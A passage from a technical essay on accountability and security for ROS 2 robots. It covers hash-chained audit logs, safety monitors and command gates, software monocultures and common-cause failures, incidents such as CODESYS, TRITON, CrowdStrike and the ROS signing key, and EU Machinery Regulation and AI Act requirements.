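where eᵢ is the content of entry i, H is the hash function and hᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash. The log format in *Traceable World State* (2026), a framework for recording a robot's model of its surroundings, works in this way. Its checking program stops at the first invalid entry and reports the line.

Suppose entry 47 records a speed of 1.4 metres per second and somebody changes it to 0.4. The entry no longer matches its own hash. If the person recalculates that hash, entry 48 no longer matches, so they would have to recalculate every later hash in the log as well.

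But anyone who can rewrite the whole file can recalculate all the later hashes. An hour of entries at 100 a second needs 360,000 calculations, which a computer can finish within seconds. Deleting the end of the log is even simpler, because the remaining entries still form a valid chain. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for genetic designs, acknowledges both weaknesses in that system's log. An intruder with full rights on a robot's main computer, which the flaw in Unitree's Go2 allowed, could delete the entries for the last ten minutes before an accident and leave a log that passes every check.

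The remedy is to keep the latest hash and the number of entries somewhere the intruder can't reach. Sending one hash a second takes about 115 kilobytes an hour, which even a poor mobile connection can carry. The intruder can still rewrite entries made since the last hash left the robot, so if the robot has been offline for an hour, the last hour of its log is unprotected.

Whoever holds the outside copy must also be independent. *Agent Flight Recorder*, a 2026 design for logging the actions of AI agents, objects to cloud logs whose integrity depends on trusting the operator, who may be a party to the dispute. A robot manufacturer that stores its customers' logs may be a party too. One alternative is a timestamp authority, a service that signs a hash together with the time. *NovaFabric* (2026), another system for AI agents, has several independent witnesses sign each checkpoint so that a dishonest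 log keeper cannot show different versions of the log to different people.

Signing the entries on the robot gives weaker protection, because an intruder with full rights may be able to use the signing key. A robot can limit the damage by regularly deriving a new key from the old one and erasing the old one. *NovaFabric* credits a similar idea to Schneier and Kelsey. Changing keys this way protects entries from before the break-in, but the intruder can still add validly signed false entries afterwards.

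### Recording what a monitor changed

The developer who started a 2026 forum thread, *The accountability gap in ROS2*, argued that a bag shows what a robot did, but that somebody has to work out by hand which safety rule made it do so. Another developer replied that tools for tracing software to its requirements already exist, and that using a log file with a spreadsheet is legitimate but doesn't scale. They agreed that investigations need to become less laborious. Slow investigations are workable in aviation because accidents there are rare.

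One participant offered a small monitor that sits between the planner and the wheels. In its sample record, the planner commands 0.8 metres per second, the monitor sends 0, and the cause is listed as wheel slip. A bag containing only the final command would show that the robot stopped, but not that the planner had commanded it to keep moving. This record is easy to produce and would be a sensible minimum for any monitor.

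A different tool, Sentinel Ledger, is designed to let a robot move only when its commands are logged. It writes each record before forwarding the command, and a gate near the motors accepts a command only if it arrives inside a record that extends the log's hash chain. Its developer discloses that the gate cannot check whether the record has reached the disk, and that one unrecorded command can pass before the gap in the log becomes detectable. So far the tool has run only on a simulated conveyor. On a moving robot, a full disk could block every command, so the gate would need to let stop commands through without a record.

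Like a safety monitor, such a gate is easiest to install as a ROS node but hardest to bypass when it is built into the wheel driver. A participant in the thread recommended starting with a node and moving the gate into the driver later.

Writing every record safely also takes time. Before adding an entry, the software in *Traceable World State* checks the entire chain, then waits for the operating system to save the new entry. At 100 entries a second, it would perform about 65 billion entry checks in the first hour. This design suits occasional updates, but a log of motor commands would have to limit its checks to the latest link and perhaps save entries in batches, which could lose the last batch in a power cut.

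Another developer in the thread built Quaill, a program that examines a finished bag to determine whether a person or the robot was in control at each moment. The trial used the real ROS 2 recorder with a simulated robot. All 1,694 links in the chain matched messages in the bag, and the program identified four handovers of control. With a standard bag, recorded without Quaill's extra nodes, the program could not establish who was in control or whether the bag was intact. In another run, the recorder crashed before its first write and left an empty file. These results all come from the developer's tests of their own tool.

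### How much to keep

An uncompressed colour image of 640 by 480 pixels takes up 640 × 480 × 3 = 921,600 bytes. Three cameras recording these images at 30 frames a second produce about 83 megabytes a second, or 299 gigabytes an hour. Seven joint commands of eight bytes each, sent 100 times a second, take up 20 megabytes an hour. A one-terabyte drive would hold little more than three hours of the images but over five years of the commands.

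A robot's owner can keep commands, interventions, model versions and operator actions for years at almost no cost. A 32-byte hash for each set of joint commands would add about 12 megabytes an hour.

Images have to be logged more selectively. A policy that produces five outputs a second, each from one image per camera, uses a sixth of the frames. Those frames take up about 50 gigabytes an hour, or 400 for an eight-hour shift. Ordinary video compression would shrink them much further, but it alters the pixels, so the policy might respond differently when an investigator reruns it on the compressed images.

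Recorders in other vehicles overwrite their oldest data. According to *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), an aircraft's flight data recorder typically holds 17 to 25 hours, while a car's may hold as little as 30 seconds. Rosbag2 has a similar snapshot mode, which keeps recent messages in memory and writes them to disk on request. Thirty seconds of data from the three cameras would need about 2.5 gigabytes of memory, or up to twice that because of how Rosbag2 manages its buffer.

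In snapshot mode, the images in memory disappear if the main computer loses power in an accident, and nobody requests a snapshot if no program or person notices the accident. Since April 2026, rosbag2 can also record to disk continuously and limit the number of files it keeps. This is better for an audit log because most of the recording survives a power cut. The robot could then keep the few minutes around every emergency stop, protective stop or monitor intervention until someone has reviewed them. An injured person may not complain until the following week, so the ordinary recordings should last at least several days where storage permits.

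### Logs in people's homes

In a home, the logged images show residents, children and visitors, some of whom may not know that the robot is recording. Even a log without images can reveal the layout of the rooms and when people are usually out. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) left open what a robot's recorder should store, for how long, and how to protect privacy. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that hash chaining does not keep logs confidential, and that sensitive logs also need access controls and encryption.

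The robot can store each image in a separate encrypted file and put only the image's hash in the hash chain. The resident can then delete the image without breaking the chain, and an outside witness receives nothing that shows the inside of the house. If the resident later hands over a saved image, an investigator can check it against the hash. Nobody can recover a deleted image, so a short storage period protects privacy but leaves investigators with less evidence.

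Arranging the hashes as a tree also lets the owner disclose one entry without the rest. The tree combines hashes in pairs until a single value covers the whole log. To prove that one entry belongs to a log of a million, the owner needs to supply only about 20 other hashes. The owner could release the seconds around an accident and keep the rest of the day private.

### The ethical black box

Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed in *The case for an ethical black box* that all robots carry an equivalent of the flight data recorder, which would continuously store sensor readings and internal status. They argued that investigators need it to discover how and why a robot caused an accident, and that the public is unlikely to trust robots without it. Winfield described the box in 2021 as conceptually a simple data logger, and it makes no ethical judgements despite its name.

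The proposal became a research project called RoboTIPS, which built and tested recorders for two small robots, the e-puck and the MIRO (Robohub, *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box*, 2022). In *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) published a first draft, for discussion, of a standard for a device or software module that records sensor data, actuator data and control decisions. A common format would let an investigator read logs from different manufacturers with the same tools. A ROS 2 recorder could write logs in that format.

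The project also staged accidents. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes one in which a volunteer wore a powered frame that supports the upper body. Other volunteers, acting as investigators, interviewed the wearer and the witnesses, then used their testimony and the recorder's data to work out what happened, why, and how to prevent it from happening again.

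Such trials show how people can use a log in an investigation. Witnesses can describe things the robot never sensed, such as what the wearer was trying to do. Because the researchers devised the accident, the trial is weaker evidence of how often a recorder would reveal a cause nobody already knew.

### Replaying a decision without explaining it

An investigator with a complete log can rerun the policy on the same images, instruction and joint readings. The model and its software must be the same versions as in the original run. Many policies also use random numbers, so the log must include those numbers or the seed that generated them. If the policy takes earlier images into account, the investigator needs those too. Differences between graphics processors can still change the result slightly.

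If the replay produces the command in the log, the policy very probably issued it, and the investigator can rule out an intruder or a transmission error. If the replay produces a very different command, the log lacks an input, somebody has altered the log, or the robot was running another model.

The investigator can also change one input at a time. Suppose the policy outputs 1.2 metres per second both for the original image and for a copy with the person edited out. In that scene, the person's presence made no difference to the speed. The test does not explain why training produced a policy that ignored the person, or show in which other scenes it would do the same. It also covers only one decision. A different command would have moved the robot to a place where the recorded images no longer apply, so testing what would have happened next requires a simulator.

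*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* predicted that a black-box recorder would let investigators discover exactly why a robot made a wrong decision. The prediction concerned robots with an ethical governor, a separate component that reasons about whether an action is acceptable. If the governor uses explicit rules, the log can show which rule led to the decision. A learned policy computes its output from a very large number of internal values. A robot could save all of them, but a person could not read them as a reason for the decision.

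The developer who started the ROS thread accepted that explaining a neural network's choice is largely intractable. He proposed that the model only suggest actions, while fixed rules decide whether to carry them out and the log records where the two differ. But if a policy outputs a continuous stream of movements, the model still chooses every movement within the limits. Engineers can still use the log to find which limits were in force and why they let a dangerous command through, and a limit is much easier to correct than a learned policy.

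## Does a shared layer concentrate risk?

Building gates, permission systems and audit logs once costs less than rebuilding them for every make of robot. But when many robots run the same code, they all share its errors. Security researchers call this a monoculture, after fields planted with a single crop that one disease can destroy. Dan Geer and six co-authors argued against software monocultures in 2003, when most personal computers ran Microsoft Windows. Similarly, if a single robot's safety monitor depends on the same software as the controller it checks, one fault can disable both.

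### The monoculture argument in numbers

The argument against a shared layer rests on four premises:

1. Many robots run the same software stack, meaning the whole set of layers from the operating system up.
2. A critical flaw in the stack is therefore present in all of them.
3. An attacker or a faulty update can reach most of these robots before their owners can respond.
4. A million failures in one week do more harm than a million failures spread over twenty years.

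Suppose there are a million robots, and each software stack has a 5 per cent chance per year of a critical flaw that disables every robot running it. If all the robots run one stack, flaws disable an average of 0.05 × 1,000,000 = 50,000 robots a year. If they are split equally among ten independent stacks, the average is 10 × 0.05 × 100,000, which is also 50,000.

The failures are distributed differently. With one stack, all million robots fail together in 5 per cent of years, and none fail in the rest. With ten stacks, the chance that at least one has a critical flaw in a given year is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. Usually only one stack is flawed, so 100,000 robots fail. The chance that all ten have a critical flaw in the same year is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion.

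Diversity therefore does not reduce the average number of failures, and the case for it depends on simultaneous failures being worse. Limited repair capacity is one reason they might be. If technicians can repair 100,000 robots a week, a failure of the single stack takes ten weeks to clear. The average robot waits five weeks, so 5 million robot-weeks of work are lost, or 250,000 a year averaged over twenty years. A failure of one of the ten stacks takes a week to clear, and 50,000 robot-weeks are lost. With one such failure every two years, the average loss is 25,000 robot-weeks a year, a tenth of the loss with a single stack, as long as the failures do not overlap.

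Other kinds of harm do not grow this way. If a flawed robot has a fixed chance of injuring someone before it is switched off, both arrangements cause the same number of injuries on average. An owner who uses robots of all ten kinds also has to deal with a failure in 40 per cent of years instead of 5 per cent.

The results change if the stacks differ in quality or are not really independent:

| Arrangement | Average robots affected per year | Years in which some robots fail | Years in which all fail |
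|---|---|---|---|
| One stack, 5% chance of a flaw | 50,000 | 5% | 5% |
| Ten independent stacks, 5% each | 50,000 | 40% | almost none |
| One stack, with shared review lowering the chance to 1% | 10,000 | 1% | 1% |
| Ten stacks, each with a 2% chance of its own flaw, plus a 3% chance in a library they all use | 49,400 | 21% | 3% |

Shared review could lower the chance of a flaw because the teams could check one stack together instead of each checking its own. If that chance fell to 1 per cent, the single stack would cause a fifth as many failures as the ten separate stacks. In the repair example, it would still lose more working time, 50,000 robot-weeks a year against 25,000. The losses would be equal if the chance fell to 0.5 per cent. But wide use does not guarantee careful review. A large share of the world's websites relied on the encryption library OpenSSL, but only a handful of people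 were maintaining it when researchers found the Heartbleed flaw in 2014.

The shared library removes most of the benefit of having ten stacks. Each stack has nearly the same chance of a flaw as before, but all the robots fail together in 3 per cent of years. Counting brands or products can therefore overstate how diverse a group of robots is.

A single stack also needs only one patch. Suppose that patch reaches every robot in two weeks, while the owners of ten smaller stacks take twenty weeks on average to patch theirs. The single stack leaves robots exposed for 0.05 × 1,000,000 × 2 = 100,000 robot-weeks a year, compared with 1,000,000 for the ten stacks. The faster patch prevents harm only if it works and arrives before the attack.

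The premise that one flaw is present everywhere is only partly true of ROS 2. ROS 2 accounts for most ROS downloads, but the robots that run it use different releases, messaging systems and configurations. For example, a programming error in one DDS product does not affect a robot that uses Zenoh. Many robots are also on networks that outsiders can't easily reach. Outsiders could more plausibly reach robots that connect to their manufacturer's cloud service or install updates automatically.

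### When a monitor and a controller fail together

Suppose a robot's controller fails to stop the robot once in every 1,000 times it should, and the safety monitor also fails once in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both fail in 0.001 × 0.001 of cases, or once in a million.

Engineers call a fault that disables several components at once a common-cause failure. A simple way to estimate its effect is to assume that a fraction β of each component's failures comes from causes they share. If p is the chance that either component fails, the chance that both fail is

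P = βp + ((1 − β)p)².

With p = 0.001 and β = 0.05, this gives 0.00005 + 0.0000009, or about 51 in a million. Sharing 5 per cent of the failures makes a double failure about 51 times as likely as it would be if the components failed independently. In a fleet of 1,000 robots that each need to stop for a hazard once a day, both components would fail together about 19 times a year, compared with about once every 2.7 years if they were independent.

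Nearly all of that risk comes from the first term, so adding copies of the monitor barely reduces it. A third component of the same kind would lower the figure only from 51 to 50 in a million, because the shared fault would disable it too. Reducing the shared fraction from 5 to 1 per cent would lower the figure to 11 in a million.

If the controller and the monitor both run on ROS 2, a computer crash, an overloaded processor, a full disk or a bug in their shared messaging library could make them fail together. Running them as separate processes protects each one's memory but does not remove these causes. A shared camera could also make both fail, even if they run on different computers. No one seems to have measured β for a learned policy and its monitor on ROS 2, so 5 per cent is only an illustration.

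If a crash takes down both the policy and the monitor, a timeout in the wheel controller stops the robot. The timeout does not stop it if a slow computer keeps delivering old commands on schedule. Engineers looking for shared faults should therefore concentrate on those that leave the robot moving.

### CODESYS and shared code in industrial controllers

Factories already have a shared software layer that resembles robot middleware. Many manufacturers build CODESYS Control into their programmable logic controllers, the small computers that read sensors and operate motors, valves and pumps. *PLC2Shell* (Limes Security, 2 December 2026) reports about 40 vulnerabilities in CODESYS products, eleven of which are public. The worst has a severity of 9.8 out of 10 and lets anyone who can reach a controller's programming interface over the network run code on the controller without a password.

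Limes Security cites vendor figures that more than 500 manufacturers have built about 1,000 types of device on CODESYS, and that well over 10 million compatible controllers are in use. These figures cover the whole ecosystem, and nobody has published a count of the vulnerable controllers. The researchers took over CODESYS software on three operating systems and on one physical controller from Schneider Electric. The intrusion survived a restart on their laboratory devices. Operators might not notice an intrusion, because the compromised controller also supplies the values on their screens.

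One of the 26 affected products is CODESYS Safety SIL2, a version for controllers that perform safety functions. The Hacker News reports that nobody has demonstrated that the flaw could defeat a certified safety function in use. Still, the ordinary and safety versions contained the same flaw, which shows how a common-cause failure could arise. A factory that ran both might wrongly think it had two independent layers of protection.

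The Safety SIL2 version was among the 13 products with a fix. Fixes for the other 13, including the Linux versions, were planned for a release later in December. The US cybersecurity agency CISA had recorded no attacks, but judged that an attacker could automate them, which would make it easier to reach many controllers quickly.

The owner of an ordinary industrial computer can install a CODESYS fix directly, but where CODESYS is part of a controller's firmware, the owner has to wait for the device's manufacturer to release an update. Some manufacturers take a long time. In February 2026, CERT@VDE (2026), which coordinates security advisories for industrial equipment, listed old CODESYS flaws among the problems in a software suite from the automation company Festo. CODESYS had fixed one of them in version 3.5.17.10, many versions before the 3.5.22.50 release that fixes the December flaw.

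This combination is bad because the flaw affects all the manufacturers, but they have no shared way to repair it. ROS 2 has much the same structure. Its developers can publish a corrected library, but most robots receive it only if the manufacturer builds and ships new software. The advantage of a single patch therefore depends on both who controls the updates and how many robots run the same code.

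### Two warnings from outside robotics

CrowdStrike, a computer security company, caused a worldwide failure on 19 July 2024 by sending a faulty configuration file to its Falcon software on Windows computers. No attacker was involved. Falcon runs in the core of the operating system, so the error crashed the whole machine. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers crashed, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines. But many large organisations used Falcon, so airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed procedures.

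CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers could not start properly to receive the correction, so technicians had to repair them one at a time. CrowdStrike had been sending this type of file to all customers at once, and afterwards it introduced staged releases.

A shared safety gate for robots could fail in a similar way. If an update mistakenly set the speed limit to zero, every robot that installed it would stop. A stopped warehouse cart would be a nuisance, but the problem would be worse if the robot were carrying medicine or standing in a road. The case also shows that market share can be a poor measure of concentration. A layer that runs on 1 per cent of robots could still cause serious disruption if those robots make most of the deliveries in a region's hospitals.

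The opposite approach, giving safety its own controllers, also carries risk. In 2017, intruders at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia used the TRITON malware against Schneider Electric's Triconex controllers, which were meant to shut the plant down when something went wrong. These were separate from the plant's ordinary control system, but the intruders could reach them over the network. Each controller had a physical key switch that could block changes to its program, but operators had left it in the position that allowed changes.

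The intrusion was discovered because some controllers shut down part of the plant. The security company FireEye reported that a check comparing the program code on the controllers' redundant processors had failed, which triggered a safe shutdown. The redundancy therefore helped even though the processors shared a design. Nobody was hurt, but the intruders had reached the equipment meant to protect the plant if everything else failed.

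### The ROS build servers and signing key

Most developers install ROS as ready-made packages from a common repository. Servers build the packages from source code, and a signing key marks them as genuine. A developer's computer accepts any package with a valid signature, so anyone who controlled the servers and the key could in principle send malicious software to every user who updates.

In 2019, intruders got into the server that built packages for ROS 1. *Security issue on ROS build farm* (Gerkey, 2019), written for Open Robotics, reported that the intruders had enough access to read the private signing key and to place packages in the public repository. Open Robotics had no reason to believe they had done either, but couldn't rule it out. ROS 2 packages used the same key, so the break-in also forced a key change for ROS 2.

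Later posts in the same thread say the evidence pointed to an ordinary attack by a group looking for free computing power. If so, the intruders may never have realised what they had reached. Open Robotics took the server offline, created a new key and rebuilt the packages for four versions of ROS 1 in about a week and a half. It moved the packages for unsupported versions, without rebuilding them, to a separate archive with its own key and told users to assess the risk themselves. CNCF TAG Security's *Security issue on ROS build farm*, an entry in a catalogue of attacks on software suppliers, notes that users also had to replace the old key by hand.

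The replacement key caused the next failure. In their haste, the team had published it with a default expiry date two years ahead. Somebody asked about the date, but nobody acted, according to *Post-mortem* (Scott and nuclearsandwich, 2021). (The second name is the forum name of a ROS team member.) The key expired on 29 May 2021, and users everywhere began to get errors when they installed or updated ROS. The packages remained secure. Open Robotics extended the key to 1 June 2025 and planned to deliver future keys through ordinary software updates, so that users would not have to replace them by hand.

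That took almost four years. In the thread *Again... Snapshot repo GPG key expired*, the infrastructure team described the signing keys as in many ways its most important assets, because trust in the software depends on them. It added that almost any change to them would require manual work on every system that used the repositories. This had led to "a bit of paralysis" while the team tried to design a single perfect migration. So many people depended on the key that the team hesitated to change it, although regular changes would have limited the damage from a theft.

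The new system arrived shortly before the 2025 deadline. The *ROS signing key migration guide* (2025), from the ROS Infrastructure PMC, the committee that runs the project's servers, announced a package containing both the key and the repository settings. Users who install it will receive later keys through normal updates. But many had not installed it by 1 June. According to replies in the guide's thread, official ROS images for Docker contained the expired key until maintainers rebuilt them, and the archive's separate key, which the new package did not cover, had also expired. One user in the thread reported that many automated build jobs had been failing for nearly a week.

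The 2021 and 2025 expiries blocked installations and updates, but robots already running could keep working. The same mistake in a shared safety layer could be more serious. If robots needed a signed permission, renewed every hour, to run a learned policy, and the signing key expired, all of them would stop running their policies within the hour. The renewal system would need keys with overlapping validity periods and someone responsible for replacing them before they expire.

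### Cloud services that connect one maker's robots

Robots from a single manufacturer often share a cloud service, and recent flaws in such services exposed many machines at once. Unitree's service for the G1 EDU humanoid gave a robot's secret key to any logged-in account without checking that the account's owner owned that robot. Combined with other flaws, the key let someone within Bluetooth range take full control of the computer that moves the robot.

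According to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026), Unitree corrected the ownership check in July 2026, before Laflamme published the research in August. That one change blocked the published method for robots whose keys had not already leaked, without any action by owners. Unitree released new firmware on 1 September that reportedly blocks the remaining steps, but Laflamme had not checked it, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.

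Laflamme also said the attack could spread from one G1 to the next, which he tested on two robots in one room. IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reports a similar claim by researchers about an earlier Bluetooth flaw in four Unitree models, two four-legged and two humanoid. The researchers said an infected robot could find others nearby and create a network of compromised robots without human help.

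A test on two robots shows that one can infect another, but not that an outbreak would grow. Whether it grows depends on R, the average number of robots each infected one passes the malware to before somebody cleans it. If R is 0.5, an outbreak that starts with one robot reaches an average of 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 robots, including the first, and then dies out. If R is above 1, the outbreak can keep growing. Bluetooth has a short range, so R would probably be low for a humanoid that works alone and much higher in a laboratory or warehouse with dozens of them.

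The flaw in Shark's vacuums let an attacker use a certificate taken from one vacuum to command others remotely. It could expose live camera pictures, maps of the home and Wi-Fi passwords. Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands* (2026) reports that the researcher, who publishes as tokay0, saw about 1.5 million serial numbers in a single cloud region, though he tested the commands only on his own vacuums.

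One stolen certificate could not expose every Shark vacuum, because each certificate worked only in its own region. tokay0 reported the flaw on 1 March, but the company did not fix it until 20 July, even though the repair needed only a change in the cloud. A change to a cloud service can protect every robot within minutes, but owners cannot make the change themselves and must wait for the manufacturer. According to Tom's Hardware, a permissions flaw exposed about 6,700 of DJI's Romo vacuums in February, and DJI corrected it within weeks.

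None of these cases depended on a common middleware such as ROS 2. Avoiding a shared robot layer would not remove the risk that many robots fail together, because a manufacturer's robots can all depend on the same cloud service.

### Fragmented software and late patches

Defenders of a shared layer reply that the realistic alternative is a large number of private stacks, not ten well-maintained ones. Many would be written by small companies that might have no security staff and could stop supporting a product after a few years. A flaw in one of these stacks affects fewer robots but may last much longer, since robots on a stack that never receives a patch stay exposed until somebody scraps them.

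The available figures partly support this reply. The Robotic Hacking Community confirmed fixes for a much smaller share of robot flaws than of flaws in AI software. Developers of AI software often use common open-source components with many maintainers, which might explain part of the gap. But the figures don't compare shared with private robot software, and AI software is also easier to update than a machine in a factory. ROS is a mixed example, since users kept downloading ROS 1 in large numbers after official support ended.

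A rare software stack once had some protection because few people studied it, but AI is weakening that protection. Researchers at Anthropic tested Claude models on code with 21 known historical bugs, and the models found 11 of them without hints, as Modern Robotics & A.I. reports. The models also found more than a hundred bugs in a part of the Linux kernel that checks whether small programs are safe to run, and its maintainers are patching them. Attackers can search an obscure robot's software in the same way. A shared project has maintainers who can run the search first and fix the bugs they find, whereas a small company may have nobody to do so.

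When robots share a software layer, a common patch can fix a flaw in all of them quickly. This would prevent most of the harm from flaws that an attacker would exploit slowly, robot by robot. It would help much less against a faulty update or an automated attack that spreads within an hour. A shared layer could therefore improve security in most years and still be the cause of the most harmful year.

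### Several implementations behind one interface

A common interface lets robots share tools and safety settings without all running the same code. ROS 2 already does this for messaging through its middleware interface, rmw. If a messaging system had a critical flaw with no fix yet, a robot's owner could switch to a different system until the fix arrived. The owner would need to have already tested the replacement and any security settings it requires.

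The benefit of having several implementations depends on how many robots use each one. Suppose 80 per cent of a million robots keep the default, 10 per cent use a second product, and two others have 5 per cent each. A flaw in the default still disables 800,000 robots at once. These four products reduce the year-to-year variation in failures only as much as about one and a half products with equal market shares would. More diversity would require manufacturers to choose products other than the default, which most have little reason to do.

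Separate implementations can also contain the same mistakes. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, students at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification. The versions were individually reliable, but several of them failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. An error in the specification would affect every version that followed it, as happened when a flaw in the DDS Security standard exposed private details in every implementation.

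For a safety gate, the most useful things to share may be a format for declaring limits and a public set of tests. Two teams could then write separate gates that read the same limits file. Any mistake in the file would affect both gates, but they would probably have fewer programming errors in common than if they shared code.

### Updates in stages

Staged updates reduce the damage from a faulty release without requiring a second implementation. The manufacturer sends the update to 1 per cent of robots, waits, and continues only if they work normally. Among a million robots, an error that appears at startup would then disable 10,000 instead of all of them. Each robot should also keep the previous version and return to it automatically if the new one fails to start. Otherwise, technicians might have to visit every disabled robot, as they did with the computers that CrowdStrike's update crashed.

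When an update repairs a flaw that attackers are already using, a first stage that lasts a week leaves 990,000 robots vulnerable during that time. An urgent fix could go through the same stages in hours, but errors that take a day to appear would then reach every robot. Owners can further reduce the risk from a bad update by dividing their own robots into groups. A hospital with 20 delivery robots could update ten of them on one day and the rest two days later, so that a bad update would not stop all its deliveries.

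### An independent safety channel

A separate safety controller addresses both the monoculture and the common-cause problem. Suppose a flaw in shared middleware causes each of the million robots to make one dangerous movement. If every robot has an independent safety controller that fails once in 1,000 demands, about 1,000 robots would not stop. That is still a serious accident, but the other 999,000 would stop in time.

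This calculation assumes that the flaw cannot reach the safety channel. The CODESYS case shows that a safety product can contain the same code as the ordinary one, and TRITON shows that separate hardware isn't enough if intruders can reprogram it over a network. A buyer therefore needs to ask what software the safety controller runs, who else uses it, and whether the main computer can change it. The channel should also have its own sensor and power supply where possible, because the failure of a shared camera or battery could disable both the main computer and the safety channel.

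Safety controllers can form a monoculture too. A few companies might supply them for most robots, and one flaw could then weaken the protection on all of them. Each controller has a small, fixed job, so it needs less code than ROS 2 and fewer updates, and engineers can examine it much more thoroughly. A physical switch that blocks remote changes would stop a network intruder from altering the controller, as long as people leave the switch in the right position. But someone would then have to visit every robot to repair a flaw. If technicians could visit 100,000 robots a week, repairing a million would take ten weeks.

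## What laws and safety standards require, and from whom

Command gates, audit logs and separate safety controllers cost money, so some robots will lack them unless a law or a customer requires them. A law could place the duty to provide them on the developer of the shared software, the robot's manufacturer, the integrator that installs the robot in a workplace, or the operator that runs it. European law places most of this duty on the manufacturer. The United States has also restricted mobile robots, but its restrictions depend on where the robots are built.

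### The robot maker's duties from January 2027

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. TÜV NORD's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* describes this as a cut-off date with no transition period, so a robot that reaches the market on 19 January still falls under the old rules. In January 2026, trade associations asked in CEMA's *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026) for the cybersecurity provisions to be delayed. An amendment in July 2026 changed other parts of the regulation but not the date.

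The regulation binds the manufacturer, meaning whoever makes a machine, or has it designed or made, and sells it under their own name. A company that builds a robot for its own use also counts as a manufacturer. The regulation does not cover machines designed for military use or temporary research use in laboratories. It also excludes household appliances that other EU product laws cover, which probably include robot vacuums.

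Annex III requires the maker to identify the software and data that safety depends on and protect them against accidental or intentional corruption. Connecting another device to the machine must not lead to a hazardous situation, and the control system must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to cause one. A robot that accepts commands from anyone on its network, as Unitree's Go2 did, would have trouble meeting these requirements.

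The maker also sets the limits of the safety functions in a risk assessment. After that, neither the operator nor the machine may change the settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. The LeRobot guides with instructions for removing a motor limit would be a poor model for a commercial robot. Developers could still adjust the limits of a shared safety gate during design, but the maker would have to lock any limit that protects people before selling the robot.

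Annex III requires most machines to have an emergency stop that works in every operating mode and does not create additional risks. Losing the network connection must not create a hazard or keep the machine from stopping. Machines must also be stable enough not to fall, which is difficult for a humanoid. Where current technology cannot fully meet a requirement, the maker has to come as close as possible. The annex does not require a command that remotely disables a whole fleet.

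### When software counts as a safety component

A software developer can also be a manufacturer under the Machinery Regulation. The regulation treats software as a safety component if the developer intends it to perform a safety function and sells it separately, if its failure would endanger people, and if the machine can work without it or with an ordinary component in its place.

Standard ROS 2 does not fit this definition, because it has no defined safety function and a robot built on it can't run without it. A safety monitor sold as a ROS 2 add-on could fit, and the company selling it would then have a manufacturer's duties for it. Giving the monitor away would not by itself remove those duties, because the regulation covers free products that a business supplies as part of its commercial activity. A volunteer who published a similar monitor outside any commercial activity would fall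 outside the regulation, and a robot maker that used the monitor would have to show that it was safe.

### Required records

The Machinery Regulation requires three kinds of record, none of which amounts to a full audit log:

- **Software on the machine.** The robot must be able to show at any time which installed software it needs to operate safely.
- **Changes.** The robot must collect evidence of any intervention in its software or configuration, legitimate or not. The log of interventions and of new versions of the safety software must cover five years from each upload.
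- **Safety decisions.** Machines with "self-evolving behaviour" must record how their software-based safety systems make decisions and keep the data for one year.

"Intervention" here means tampering with or changing the software, rather than a safety monitor overriding a command. After the collision at the loading door, these records could show which version of the safety software was running and whether someone had altered it. They need not include the camera images or the speeds the policy requested.

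The regulation requires the last two records only so that a maker can demonstrate compliance when a national authority makes a reasoned request. It does not give injured people or insurers a right to see them, although a court might order disclosure under other laws. A hash chain could help protect the records, but the regulation does not require one.

### Whether a learned policy is self-evolving

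A machine with self-evolving behaviour must also stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. These requirements are the closest the regulation comes to requiring a gate on a learned policy's actions. A maker could enforce the movement space in middleware, in the motion controller or in a safety-rated controller. The defined task is harder to enforce for a vision-language-action model (VLA) that accepts any plain-language instruction.

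The regulation does not define "self-evolving". The term clearly applies to a robot that keeps learning after it is sold, but it is less clear whether it covers a policy whose weights were fixed before delivery, as is the case for most VLAs. Annex III mentions a "learning phase" and an intended "evolution" of behaviour, which suggests that the machine itself has to change. But Annex I refers to self-evolving behaviour that uses machine-learning approaches, which an authority could read as including a fixed model.

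If self-evolving software performs a safety function, such as detecting people and triggering a stop, an independent body has to assess it. But the maker of a conventional logic unit for safety functions can do its own assessment if it follows the relevant harmonised standards. Makers therefore have a reason to keep machine learning out of the safety functions and put a conventional controller around the policy.

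### What the AI Act now asks of robots

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically (Article 12) and to let people oversee them effectively (Article 14). Oversight includes being able to interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure. Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Companies that use the systems must assign trained people to oversee them.

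An EU amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moves the Machinery Regulation to a part of the AI Act's annex where most of the Act does not apply directly. Robot makers therefore do not have to follow the Act's Articles 12 and 14 as written when the AI is high-risk because of its role in the machine. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that, in principle, they will not need a separate conformity assessment under the AI Act.

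The Commission must instead add requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules on logging, human oversight, record keeping by providers and reporting of serious incidents. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. Until then, a new robot has to meet only the Machinery Regulation's own provisions on these subjects.

The amendment does not list Article 26, which sets out the duties of companies that use AI systems. The maker will have to design a robot for human oversight, but unless the Commission adds similar duties, a warehouse using the robot will not have to assign anyone to oversee it under the amendment. National workplace law may still require this.

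The Act treats AI in a product as high-risk only if the AI is a safety component or is itself the product, and the product needs an outside safety assessment. Under the amendment, AI is a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, which could include a policy that controls a heavy robot. But if conventional controls perform all the safety functions, the robot may not need an outside assessment, in which case the policy would not be high-risk on this ground.

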